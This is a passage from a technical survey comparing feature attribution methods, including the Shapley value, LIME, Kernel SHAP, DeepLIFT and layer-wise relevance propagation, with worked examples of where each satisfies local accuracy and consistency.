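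The six methods in Lundberg and Lee's class treat absent features in several different ways. The theorem gives Shapley values for each mapping separately, so it does not select one of the six as the best. It supports comparing each method only with the Shapley values for that method's own mapping.

### What the shared notation achieved

The best defence of Definition 1 is that it was useful. A shared notation makes it easier to compare what the constant is in each method, what it means for a feature to be absent and how the coefficients arise. Sarpong and Commey, who extend the form to integrated gradients, call it the "common language" of these methods and say the methods differ in how they compute the coefficients.

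Kernel SHAP came from comparing LIME's regression with Shapley's formula. Lundberg and Lee noticed that both produce coefficients for the same kind of function, and asked which regression weights would make the results equal. The weights they found are infinite for the vectors with no features present and with all features present. For the sickness score, this forces $\phi_0 = 0$ and makes the two attributions add up to 2. The vectors for fever alone and cough alone have equal weight, so the least-squares solution is 1 for each symptom.

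The workshop paper tested this regression on two decision trees, one that used all 10 features and one that used 3 out of 100. With an added penalty, the regression estimated the Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over sampled orders did. This practical gain does not depend on the uniqueness theorem.

The shared notation also led Lundberg and Lee to a good algorithm in Deep SHAP, their modified version of DeepLIFT. They connect DeepLIFT to Shapley values by treating its reference input as the average input and assuming that the features are independent and the network is linear. Linearity is a large assumption for a deep network, so this connection does not show that DeepLIFT's own numbers are close to Shapley values.

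### Definitions that exclude more

Later attempts to unify explanation methods put conditions on how a method obtains its numbers. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, require it to measure the effect of removing groups of features. A method in their class makes three choices: how to remove features, which behavior of the model to examine, and how to summarize the results. In symbols, the explanation is

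$$E(u), \qquad u(S) = \text{the chosen behavior when only the features in } S \text{ remain},$$

where $E$ is the summary. The behavior can be a prediction, but also a loss on one example or on a dataset.

This class contains 26 existing methods, including LIME, several versions of SHAP and permutation tests, which shuffle a feature's values and record how much the model's performance suffers. It is broader than Definition 1 in one respect, because the summary can be a set of important features instead of a list of numbers. But DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation are not among the 26, although two of the three authors had put both into the additive class in 2017. The die-rolling program also drops out, since it removes nothing. (If any function of $u$ counted as a summary, a rule that returned the same numbers for every $u$ would get back in, so the class depends on taking the word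 "summary" seriously.)

Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, start from the same three choices and make them stricter. They split the model into a sum of functions, one for each set of features, and use these to build a cooperative game $v$. Each attribution is then a weighted sum of the game's values, with weights that do not depend on the model:

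$$f = \sum_{S} g_S(f), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S} \alpha_S^{i}\, v(S)$$

For the sickness score, the pieces are the familiar 5, 5 and −8. Four ways of summarizing the game differ only in the weights $\alpha$ for fever:

| Summary | Weight on fever alone | Weight on cough alone | Weight on both | Fever's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ½ | −½ | ½ | 1 |
| Remove only this feature | 0 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
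| Include only this feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average output when the feature is present | ½ | 0 | ½ | 3.5 |

All four fit Definition 1, but with a baseline of 0, only the Shapley values add up to the score of 2. Occlusion removes one feature at a time, and RISE averages the output when a feature is present.

Gevaert and Saeys list 15 methods that use Shapley's weights and 11 that use others. Neither list includes DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation. Gevaert and Saeys also name LIME among the methods they cover. An unpenalized regression has fixed weights of this kind, but a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero would break the formula. The rule that gives fever the larger of its two contributions and cough the smaller of its two also breaks it, even though that rule has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties.

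Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turn LIME's way of entering the class into the definition. For them an explanation is the simple model that best approximates $f$ near the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple models, usually linear ones, and $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ that defines what "near" means. The loss $\ell$ must average zero exactly when $g$ and $f$ agree throughout that neighbourhood. (Losses that compare gradients meet this condition only up to a constant.)

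Eight methods fit this scheme, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, plain gradients and integrated gradients. Han and colleagues leave out DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation because these can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, which a method that approximates the function could not do. They also leave out Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation because such methods can produce attributions that don't depend on the model.

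This definition depends heavily on the choice of neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood contained only two inputs, one with all features present and one with none, every locally accurate list with the right constant would fit perfectly, including DeepLIFT's. A proper choice of neighbourhood excludes such lists, but no choice is best in general. Han and colleagues prove that for any explanation there is some neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as big as the best simple model's largest error over all inputs.

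Han and colleagues' standard also favors different methods. They ask whether a linear explanation recovers a linear model. For $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$, the gradient is 2, the model's weight, while Kernel SHAP with a filler of 0 gives 6, the weight times the input. Gradients therefore pass the test on continuous data and Kernel SHAP fails it, which they confirmed on a linear model of life expectancy. But 6 is the right answer for someone who wants to know how much of the output of 6 came from the feature.

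Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy is the most inclusive of these later schemes. They keep Lundberg and Lee's formula, fix the constant at the output for the reference input $r$, and add a target for the sum:

$$g(z) = f(r) + \sum_i \phi_i z_i, \qquad \sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(r)$$

They then describe each method by its value function, reference, path, perturbation distribution and conservation rule, which specifies what total a backward pass must preserve. This description covers DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients as well as LIME and SHAP. A method doesn't have to meet the target to be included, since they also include plain gradients, which generally miss it. Their scheme works better as a list of assumptions that a user should report than as a definition of a class to prove theorems about. When they write an attribution method as a function of the model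 and the input, they even omit the conservation rule from its parameters, although they use that rule to characterize DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.

| Scheme | What a method must do | LIME and Kernel SHAP | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT and relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundberg and Lee | return one number per feature | yes | yes, by its form | yes |
| Covert and colleagues | measure the effect of removing features | yes | not listed | not listed |
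| Gevaert and Saeys | take a weighted sum of a game's values | yes | not listed | not listed |
| Han and colleagues | approximate the model near the input | yes | yes | no |
| Sarpong and Commey | specify the assumptions behind the numbers | yes | yes | yes |

LIME and the Shapley value are related under every one of these definitions. Both use the model's outputs with different sets of features present, but they weight those outputs differently. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation are less closely related to the Shapley value. Their explanations take the same form, but the schemes that classify methods by how they compute their numbers, through removal or approximation, do not include them.

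## LIME as an additive method

Among the methods that Lundberg and Lee consider inferior to the Shapley value, only LIME gets its attributions by fitting an additive function to the model, so one can work out exactly which property it lacks. Without a penalty, the fit violates local accuracy if two features interact. Whether it also violates consistency depends on how the regression weights its data.

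### From an input to a list of coefficients

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They wanted explanations with local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches how the model behaves near the input. LIME works in five steps:

1. Describe the input by simplified features that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). The original input has a one for each of them.
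2. Switch off random selections of these features, often thousands of times, and run the model on each altered input.
3. Weight each altered input by its closeness to the original, using a function called a kernel.
4. Fit a linear function of the ones and zeros to the model's outputs, with a penalty on complexity.
5. Report the coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the $g$ that minimizes

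$$\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z')\,\bigl[f(h_x(z')) - g(z')\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where the sum runs over the sampled vectors, $\pi_x$ is the kernel and $\Omega$ is the penalty. In the original version, the penalty limits the explanation to $K$ features. LIME picks them with the lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then refits without shrinkage. The later default is ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients a little. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, argue that at the usual sample sizes this shrinkage is too small to matter.

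Users read the coefficients as changes in the prediction. In an example from *LIME*, an introductory post about the method, a classifier gives a text a 57% probability of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12, and deleting both lowers the probability to about $0.57 - 0.14 - 0.12 = 0.31$. Such coefficients cannot explain some model behavior. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no selection of superpixels can explain.

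### Images, text and tables

How much a vector counts in the regression depends on how often LIME draws it as well as on the kernel. For images, LIME keeps or switches off each superpixel with equal probability. By default, a switched-off superpixel takes on its own average colour. If a share $t$ of the superpixels remains on, the kernel gives the image the weight

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

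where the bandwidth $\nu$, 0.25 by default, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the same kernel for text, but there LIME first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then which ones.

Both versions fit the notation of Definition 1. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the default version for tabular data does not quite fit it. This default version divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To create an altered input, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from that bin. The simplified feature is one if the new value falls in the same bin as the original value, and zero otherwise.

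A vector of ones therefore returns some input from the same bins, not necessarily the original. Suppose two patients have temperatures of 38.2 and 39.5 degrees, both in the top quarter, and share a bin on every other feature. LIME gives them the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them very different scores. One explanation cannot add up to two different scores, so Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that tabular LIME lacks local accuracy.

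Binning can also give an important feature a coefficient near zero. For a linear model, a feature's LIME coefficient is its weight times the gap between its average value in the input's bin and its average over the other bins. If the input lies in the middle bin of five, this gap can be close to zero. In one experiment with ten evenly distributed features, changing from four bins to five moved every coefficient close to zero, though the model and the input stayed the same. This does not violate consistency, because moving from the other bins to the middle one leaves the average output nearly unchanged, so the feature's marginal contributions in LIME's game are also near zero.

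### Two features

Because the inputs are binary, LIME's fit to the sickness score can be calculated exactly. With equal weights and no penalty, it is the best additive fit from the discussion of local accuracy. The constant is 2 and each symptom gets its Shapley value of 1, so the fitted score with both symptoms is 4, while the actual score is 2.

The reason lies in the equations that any least-squares fit satisfies. Write $r(z') = f_x(z') - g(z')$ for the error at $z'$ and $w(z')$ for the weight of $z'$ in the regression. At the minimum,

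$$\sum_{z'} w(z')\,r(z') = 0, \qquad \sum_{z':\,z'_i = 1} w(z')\,r(z') = 0 \ \text{ for each feature } i.$$

These are the normal equations. With two features, they force the weighted error $w(z')\,r(z')$ to equal some $k$ when neither or both symptoms are present, and $-k$ when only one is. An additive function has no interaction, so all of the model's interaction $I$, which is −8 here, must be in the errors. This gives $k = I/W$, where $W$ is the sum of $1/w(z')$ over the four vectors. The error for the patient with both symptoms is $k$ divided by that patient's weight, so it is zero only if the symptoms do not interact or the weight is infinite.

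The same equations give fever's coefficient:

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = (1-q)\,v(\{\text{fever}\}) + q\,\bigl[v(\{\text{fever}\}) + I\bigr], \qquad q = \frac{1}{W}\left(\frac{1}{w_{\text{none}}} + \frac{1}{w_{\text{fever}}}\right).$$

The coefficient is a weighted average of fever's two marginal contributions, 5 and −3. The share $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the model, so the coefficient cannot fall unless one of the contributions falls. Unpenalized regression on two features is therefore consistent for any positive weights, but it generally lacks local accuracy.

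Equal weights make $q$ one half. The default image kernel gives a weight of 1 to the patient with both symptoms, about 0.50 to a patient with one and 0.0003 to a patient with neither. With the kernel's weights, the constant is 7.99 and each symptom gets −2.99. These attributions are sensible for LIME's original purpose, since removing either symptom raises this patient's score by 3. The fitted score for both symptoms, 2.003, is almost exact. But the constant is far from the baseline of 0, so the attributions add up to about −6 when the amount to divide is 2.

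As the bandwidth grows, the weights become equal and each coefficient rises from −2.99 to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau observed a similar sign change on a real text, where the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

### More than two features

With equal weights, LIME remains consistent for any number of features. Garreau and Mardaoui show that for large bandwidths the coefficient of superpixel $j$ approaches twice the difference between the model's average output with $j$ on and its overall average. This limit equals the average of $j$'s marginal contributions, taken with equal weight over all sets of the other superpixels, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. It is consistent because its weights are fixed and positive.

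But the coefficients usually don't add up to the required total. Garreau and Mardaoui tested a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape was split among $p$ superpixels, each superpixel got a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. With five superpixels, these coefficients add up to 5/16, whereas the Shapley values are 1/5 each and add up to 1. The gap is much smaller when the features interact only slightly. For Fisher's COVID-19 example, equal weights give −0.035 for the missing cough, 0.070 for the fever and 0.840 for the swab, which add up to 0.875, close to the required 0.88.

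Unequal weights can break consistency too. Suppose a model outputs 24 when features 2 and 3 are both present, outputs 0 otherwise, and ignores feature 1. Give the full input a weight of 2 and the other seven vectors a weight of 1. The normal equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
9\phi_0 + 5\phi_1 + 5\phi_2 + 5\phi_3 &= 72 \\
5\phi_0 + 5\phi_1 + 3\phi_2 + 3\phi_3 &= 48 \\
5\phi_0 + 3\phi_1 + 5\phi_2 + 3\phi_3 &= 72 \\
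5\phi_0 + 3\phi_1 + 3\phi_2 + 5\phi_3 &= 72
\end{aligned}$$

The first equation covers all eight vectors, whose weights add up to 9. Two of them have an output of 24, one with weight 1 and one with weight 2, so the weighted outputs add up to 72. Each of the other equations covers only the vectors that include a given feature. The solution is $\phi_0 = -7$, $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = \phi_3 = 13$. At the full input, the explanation gives 20 instead of 24, and the feature the model ignores gets a credit of 1.

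With equal weights, the solution would be −6, 0, 12 and 12, which gives 18 at the full input. The extra weight raises the fit there to 20, and some of the increase goes to feature 1 because it is present in the full input. This violates consistency, because replacing the model with one that always outputs 0 lowers feature 1's attribution from 1 to 0, even though feature 1 contributes nothing to either model.

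Whether LIME behaves this way depends on the version. Tabular LIME draws each feature's bin independently, and its kernel multiplies a sample's weight by the same factor for every feature whose bin has changed. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that features the model ignores then get a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. More generally, each coefficient is a weighted average of the feature's marginal contributions in the game that the bins define. In the limit of many samples, tabular LIME is therefore consistent for that game and fails only local accuracy.

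The image kernel is not a product of one factor per feature. For the same three-feature model, with the default bandwidth and no penalty, LIME assigns 0.19 to the ignored feature and 18.46 to each of the other two, and the fitted output is 22.06. Image LIME can therefore violate both properties.

Limiting the explanation to $K$ features can break consistency even with two features and equal weights. For example, a model might add 3 for fever and 2 for cough. If the explanation can include only one feature, fever gets 3. If the effect of cough then rises to 4, the lasso selects cough instead, and fever drops to 0 although its contributions have not changed.

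Lundberg and Lee's deduction about LIME mostly still holds under the repaired theorem. Without feature selection, LIME's image and text versions weight a vector only by the number of features present, so they treat interchangeable features alike and satisfy symmetry. Since their explanations generally differ from the Shapley explanation, they must lack local accuracy or consistency. The calculations above show which one fails, and by how much.

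### The Shapley kernel

In Theorem 2, Lundberg and Lee give settings that make LIME's regression return the Shapley values. They drop the penalty, keep the squared error and use the weights

$$\pi_{x'}(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

The denominator is zero when no features or all features are present, so the weight is infinite in both cases. Any error there would make the total loss infinite, so the fit must satisfy $\phi_0 = f_x(\varnothing)$ and $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = f(x)$. The second constraint is local accuracy, and the first sets its constant. A program imposes both directly by eliminating two unknowns.

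With three features, the six remaining vectors all have a weight of 1/3. In the example with the ignored feature, the constraints are $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3 = 24$. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so write $a$ for the attribution of each, which leaves $24 - 2a$ for feature 1. The sum of squared errors is

$$2(24-2a)^2 + 2a^2 + 2(24-a)^2,$$

which is smallest at $a = 12$. The ignored feature gets 0 and the total is 24.

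For three features, the constraints alone turn equal-weight LIME into the Shapley value. With four or more, the finite weights also matter. Suppose a model outputs 24 when features 2, 3 and 4 are all present and 0 otherwise, so feature 1 has no effect. With the two constraints and equal weights elsewhere, feature 1 gets 1.5 and the others get 7.5 each. These attributions correctly sum to 24, but consistency fails again. The Shapley kernel gives vectors with two features present half the weight of those with one or three, and the attributions become 0, 8, 8 and 8.

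### Why the regression returns Shapley values

Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau published an equivalent formulation of this result in 1988, before SHAP. Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that they discovered it while preparing their paper. Pei (2018) gives a short proof of the 1988 version in *Shapley, LIME and SHAP*. This version fixes the sum of the attributions and lets the weight be any function $q(s)$ of the number $s$ of features present. The solution has a closed formula, which reduces to the Shapley value when $q(s)$ is proportional to $1/\binom{M-2}{s-1}$. Lundberg and Lee's kernel is $1/\binom{M-2}{s-1}$ divided by $M$, and a constant factor does not change the fit.

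In their proof, Lundberg and Lee replace the infinite weights with a large number $c$, solve the regression and let $c$ grow. Van Batenburg points out that they assume, without proof, that the limit of these solutions solves the problem with infinite weights. The assumption holds for the sickness score. With weight $c$ on the cases with no symptoms and with both, and ½ on each single symptom, fever and cough get 1 each for every $c$, while the constant is $4/(2c+1)$, which shrinks to 0.

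Van Batenburg avoids the limit by imposing the constraints from the start. He first shows that absent features can be left out, so that all $M$ features are present. The constraints fix $\phi_0$ and express the last attribution as the total minus the others, which leaves $M - 1$ unknowns. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero then gives a system of linear equations whose matrix is

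$$\frac{M-1}{M}\,(I + J),$$

where $I$ now stands for the identity matrix and $J$ for the matrix of ones. This simple form comes from the kernel, which treats all features alike. The matrix has an inverse, so the system has one solution, and because the squared error is convex, that solution is the minimum.

Multiplying by the inverse gives each $\phi_i$ as a weighted sum of the model's outputs. If $S$ contains $i$, the output $f_x(S)$ gets the weight

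$$\frac{1}{|S|\binom{M}{|S|}} = \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(M-|S|)!}{M!},$$

and $f_x(S \setminus \{i\})$ gets the same weight with a minus sign. Pairing the two gives the Shapley formula. The last attribution is then correct too, because the Shapley values have the same total.

An exact regression needs the model's output for all $2^M$ vectors. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's practical version, uses a sample of them. Van Batenburg estimates that computing a single exact Shapley value for one of his image explanations would take at least 300 years, while the sampled regression produced the approximate explanation in about ten minutes. If the program imposes the two constraints directly, the approximate attributions have exactly the right total whatever the sample size, so a correct total isn't evidence that the sample was large enough.

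### Whether Kernel SHAP is still LIME

Lundberg and Lee describe Kernel SHAP as linear LIME plus Shapley values. It keeps the altered inputs, the additive function and the least-squares fit. But Ribeiro and colleagues define $\pi_x$ as a measure of proximity to $x$, and the Shapley kernel is not one. As Pei notes, it is high for inputs very near $x$ and very far from it, and low in between. For ten features the two kernels compare as follows:

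| Features present | LIME's image kernel | Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | infinite |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

Kernel SHAP gives an input with nine of its ten features removed the same weight as an input with one removed. This matches the Shapley value, which gives equal total weight to a feature's contributions when it is added first and when it is added last, but it does not suit someone who wants to know how small changes to the input would affect the model's output. Exact Kernel SHAP also drops LIME's limit on the number of features, which Ribeiro and colleagues included because people cannot make sense of hundreds of coefficients.

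In practice, LIME is less local than its name suggests. With the default bandwidth for tabular data, a sample that differs from the input in every bin still gets 51% of the weight of one that matches in every bin. With ten features and four bins each, only about one sample in a million matches the input in every bin, so a typical run of 5,000 samples contains none. Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME can give a feature a large coefficient where the model is flat around the input, because the output rises in a distant region that shares one of the input's bins. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), shows that for a simpler version of tabular LIME, the error of the fit near the input generally stays above zero.

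The choice of kernel still changes the results. Lundberg and Lee compared LIME's exponential kernel with their own on the two decision trees in their workshop paper. The estimated effects differed noticeably in size for the tree that used few of its features, and LIME gave some effects the opposite sign for the other tree. They present this as a reason to use the Shapley kernel, but opposite signs don't necessarily mean either method is wrong. In the sickness score, LIME's −2.99 reflects the effect of removing one symptom, while Kernel SHAP's 1 is each symptom's share of the total.

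Kernel SHAP is best understood as a way to compute Shapley values with LIME's regression. Theorem 2 gives the weights needed for local accuracy and consistency, but "Why Should I Trust You?" proposed LIME to achieve local fidelity, which the Shapley kernel does not preserve.

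## DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation as additive methods

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation use the internal layers of a neural network, whereas LIME treats a model as a black box and runs it on thousands of altered inputs. They pass the credit for the network's output backwards, layer by layer, to the input features. Consistency depends only on the outputs $f_x(S)$ for different sets $S$ of present features, but neither method computes these outputs. As a result, some of their rules give two different explanations of the same function.

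A neuron in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. In most of the examples below, that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

### DeepLIFT's rules

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, explain how far an output lies from a reference output. The user picks a reference input, such as a black image for handwritten digits, and runs the network on it to get a reference activation for every neuron. Write $\Delta t$ for the difference between neuron $t$'s activation on the actual input and its reference activation. DeepLIFT divides this difference among the neurons $x_i$ that feed into $t$ so that the contributions $C$ satisfy

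$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

This is the summation-to-delta property. At the output neuron, with $\phi_0$ equal to the reference output, it is local accuracy.

Dividing a contribution by $\Delta x_i$ gives a multiplier, $m(x_i \to t) = C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}/\Delta x_i$. It resembles a slope, but over the whole step from the reference to the input. Multipliers combine like derivatives. If the inputs $x_i$ feed a layer of neurons $y_j$ that feed an output $z$, then

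$$m(x_i \to z) = \sum_j m(x_i \to y_j)\; m(y_j \to z),$$

so one backward pass gives the contributions of all the inputs.

For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. The bias cancels because it is the same for the input and the reference. For a function of one input, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y/\Delta x$.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT for cases like $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with $(0, 0)$ as the reference. The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the reference, but it stays at 1 if only one feature is reset to 0. Gradients and one-at-a-time feature removal therefore both assign zero to each feature. From the reference to the input, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to ½. Each feature gets ½, which is also its Shapley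 value.

A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative influences on a neuron separately. Let $\Delta x^+$ be the sum of the changes that raise the neuron's total, $\Delta x^-$ the sum of those that lower it, and $x^0$ the reference total. The positive group gets

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\bigr],$$

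and the negative group gets the corresponding average. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive group and the negative group. Within each group, the rule divides the credit in proportion to the size of the changes, and this can differ from the Shapley value. For example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ outputs 1 at $(3, 1)$ and 0 if either input is 0. The Shapley values are ½ each, but RevealCancel gives ¾ and ¼.

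Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT's Rescale and RevealCancel rules by erasing up to 157 pixels from images of handwritten digits to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. Erasing the pixels that RevealCancel picked changed the network's output more than erasing those picked by the other backward methods, and using Rescale on some layers made the results worse. But on simulated DNA, RevealCancel gave less noisy results when they used it only on the last hidden layer and used Rescale on the two convolutional layers before it. The better rule depended on the task, and users of "DeepLIFT" may be using different attribution rules.

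### Relevance propagation's rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation is two years older and allows even more freedom. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output itself as the relevance of the last neuron and require the total to stay the same at every layer:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

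Layer-wise relevance propagation requires the relevance scores in each layer to sum to the model's output. This conservation law defines a set of constraints, which different algorithms may meet with different results. Conservation alone does not guarantee sensible attributions. Suppose a linear model without a bias outputs 2 because one feature adds 3 and the other subtracts 1. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the absolute values of these contributions yields 1.5 and 0.5, which add up correctly but give the second feature positive credit even though it lowered the output.

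Their basic rule for neural networks divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input added to its total:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j.$$

Since $z_j$ includes the bias $b_j$, a share $b_j/z_j$ of the relevance goes to the bias instead of the inputs. Bach and colleagues therefore say that the basic rule conserves relevance only approximately, but that one can redistribute the missing part among the inputs if necessary.

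When $z_j$ is close to zero, the basic rule can produce very large relevances of opposite signs. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small $\varepsilon$, which absorbs some more relevance. The alpha-beta rule instead normalizes positive and negative terms separately, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only inputs that raise a neuron's total receive relevance.

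*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) compares LRP settings on three image networks and 1,000 test images. Faithfulness, measured by removing the most relevant parts of an image first, gets worse when $\beta$ is too high or when the parameter $\gamma$ of a newer rule is too low.

### One function, two networks

Sundararajan and colleagues use two small networks to show that DeepLIFT's attributions depend on more than the function being explained:

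$$\begin{aligned} f(x_1, x_2) &= \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \\ g(x_1, x_2) &= \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \end{aligned}$$

The totals inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and both networks then output 0, so the two networks compute the same function. Their output is 1 at the input $(3, 1)$ and 0 at the reference $(0, 0)$.

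In the first network, $x_1$ raises the input to the outer ReLU by 3 and $x_2$ lowers it by 1, so the input goes from −1 to 1. The output rises by only 1, so the multiplier is ½, and Rescale gives 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. In the second network, the input to the inner ReLU, $x_1 - 1$, goes from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is ⅔. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. Rescale therefore gives 2 to $x_1$ and −1 to $x_2$.

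Both networks contain a threshold that keeps part of the change from reaching the output. The first network applies it after combining the two features, so Rescale reduces both contributions. The second applies it to $x_1$ alone, so $x_2$ keeps its full contribution of −1.

| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
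| DeepLIFT, Rescale | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Relevance propagation, bias left out of $z_j$ | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Relevance propagation, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Consistency rules out the Rescale row, because two models with the same outputs must get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues call the requirement that equal functions get equal attributions implementation invariance. The Shapley value satisfies it for any value function that depends only on the model's outputs. (Path-dependent TreeSHAP, whose value function depends on the shape of the tree, does not.)

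Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule holding for derivatives but not for ratios of finite differences. In a single chain of one-input functions, however, the intermediate differences cancel and the ratios multiply correctly, so the inequality they print doesn't quite explain the failure. The problem arises when a neuron combines several inputs, because the same ratio must then be used for all of them.

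It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and that training may arrive at any of them. But some of the most familiar changes that preserve the function also leave Rescale's attributions unchanged, such as reordering the hidden neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. The two networks prove that Rescale's attributions depend on more than the model's outputs, but they give little indication of how much the attributions would differ between two training runs.

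### Relevance propagation and zero references

Lundberg and Lee treat relevance propagation as DeepLIFT with all reference activations at zero. The algebra behind this is sound. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write both methods as modified gradients. At each nonlinear function $a$, the derivative gives way to one of these ratios:

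$$\text{relevance propagation: } \frac{a(z)}{z}, \qquad \text{DeepLIFT: } \frac{a(z) - a(\bar z)}{z - \bar z},$$

where $z$ is the neuron's total and $\bar z$ its reference total. (The first ratio is for the epsilon rule with a negligible $\varepsilon$, which is the basic rule.) Setting $\bar z$ and $a(\bar z)$ to zero turns the second ratio into the first.

But there may be no input that produces those zeros. In the first of the two networks above, an input of $(0, 0)$ gives the outer ReLU an input of −1 because of the bias. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + 1)$ outputs 1 when $x$ is 0, so its input and output cannot both be zero. DeepLIFT, as Shrikumar and colleagues define it, takes its reference activations from an actual reference input. Ancona and colleagues accordingly prove that the two methods agree if the reference input is zero, the network has no biases, and its nonlinear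 functions give 0 at 0.

With biases, the feature attributions may not sum to the output. In the first network, the outer ReLU receives a total input of 1, made up of 3 from $x_1$, −1 from $x_2$ and −1 from the bias. The basic rule distributes the output of 1 in the same amounts, so the feature attributions sum to 2 and the bias takes the remaining −1.

Setting $\phi_0$ to the bias's share would make the attributions sum to the output for this input. However, Lundberg and Lee's $h_x$ for relevance propagation sets every absent feature to 0. The network outputs 0 when all features are 0, so $\phi_0$ must be 0 and local accuracy fails. The bias's share also varies with the input, and it is 0 at $(0.5, 0)$, where the output is 0. The stated mapping therefore describes DeepLIFT with a zero reference, but describes relevance propagation only under Ancona and colleagues' conditions. Otherwise,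 relevance propagation belongs to the additive class only in the weak sense that it returns one number per feature.

If a network's only nonlinear function is ReLU, the basic rule of relevance propagation gives each feature its gradient times its value, as several papers found and Ancona and colleagues later noted. This is because the ratio $a(z)/z$ equals ReLU's derivative, which is 1 for a positive total and 0 for a negative one. At $(3, 1)$ the gradients are 1 and −1, so the features again get 3 and −1.

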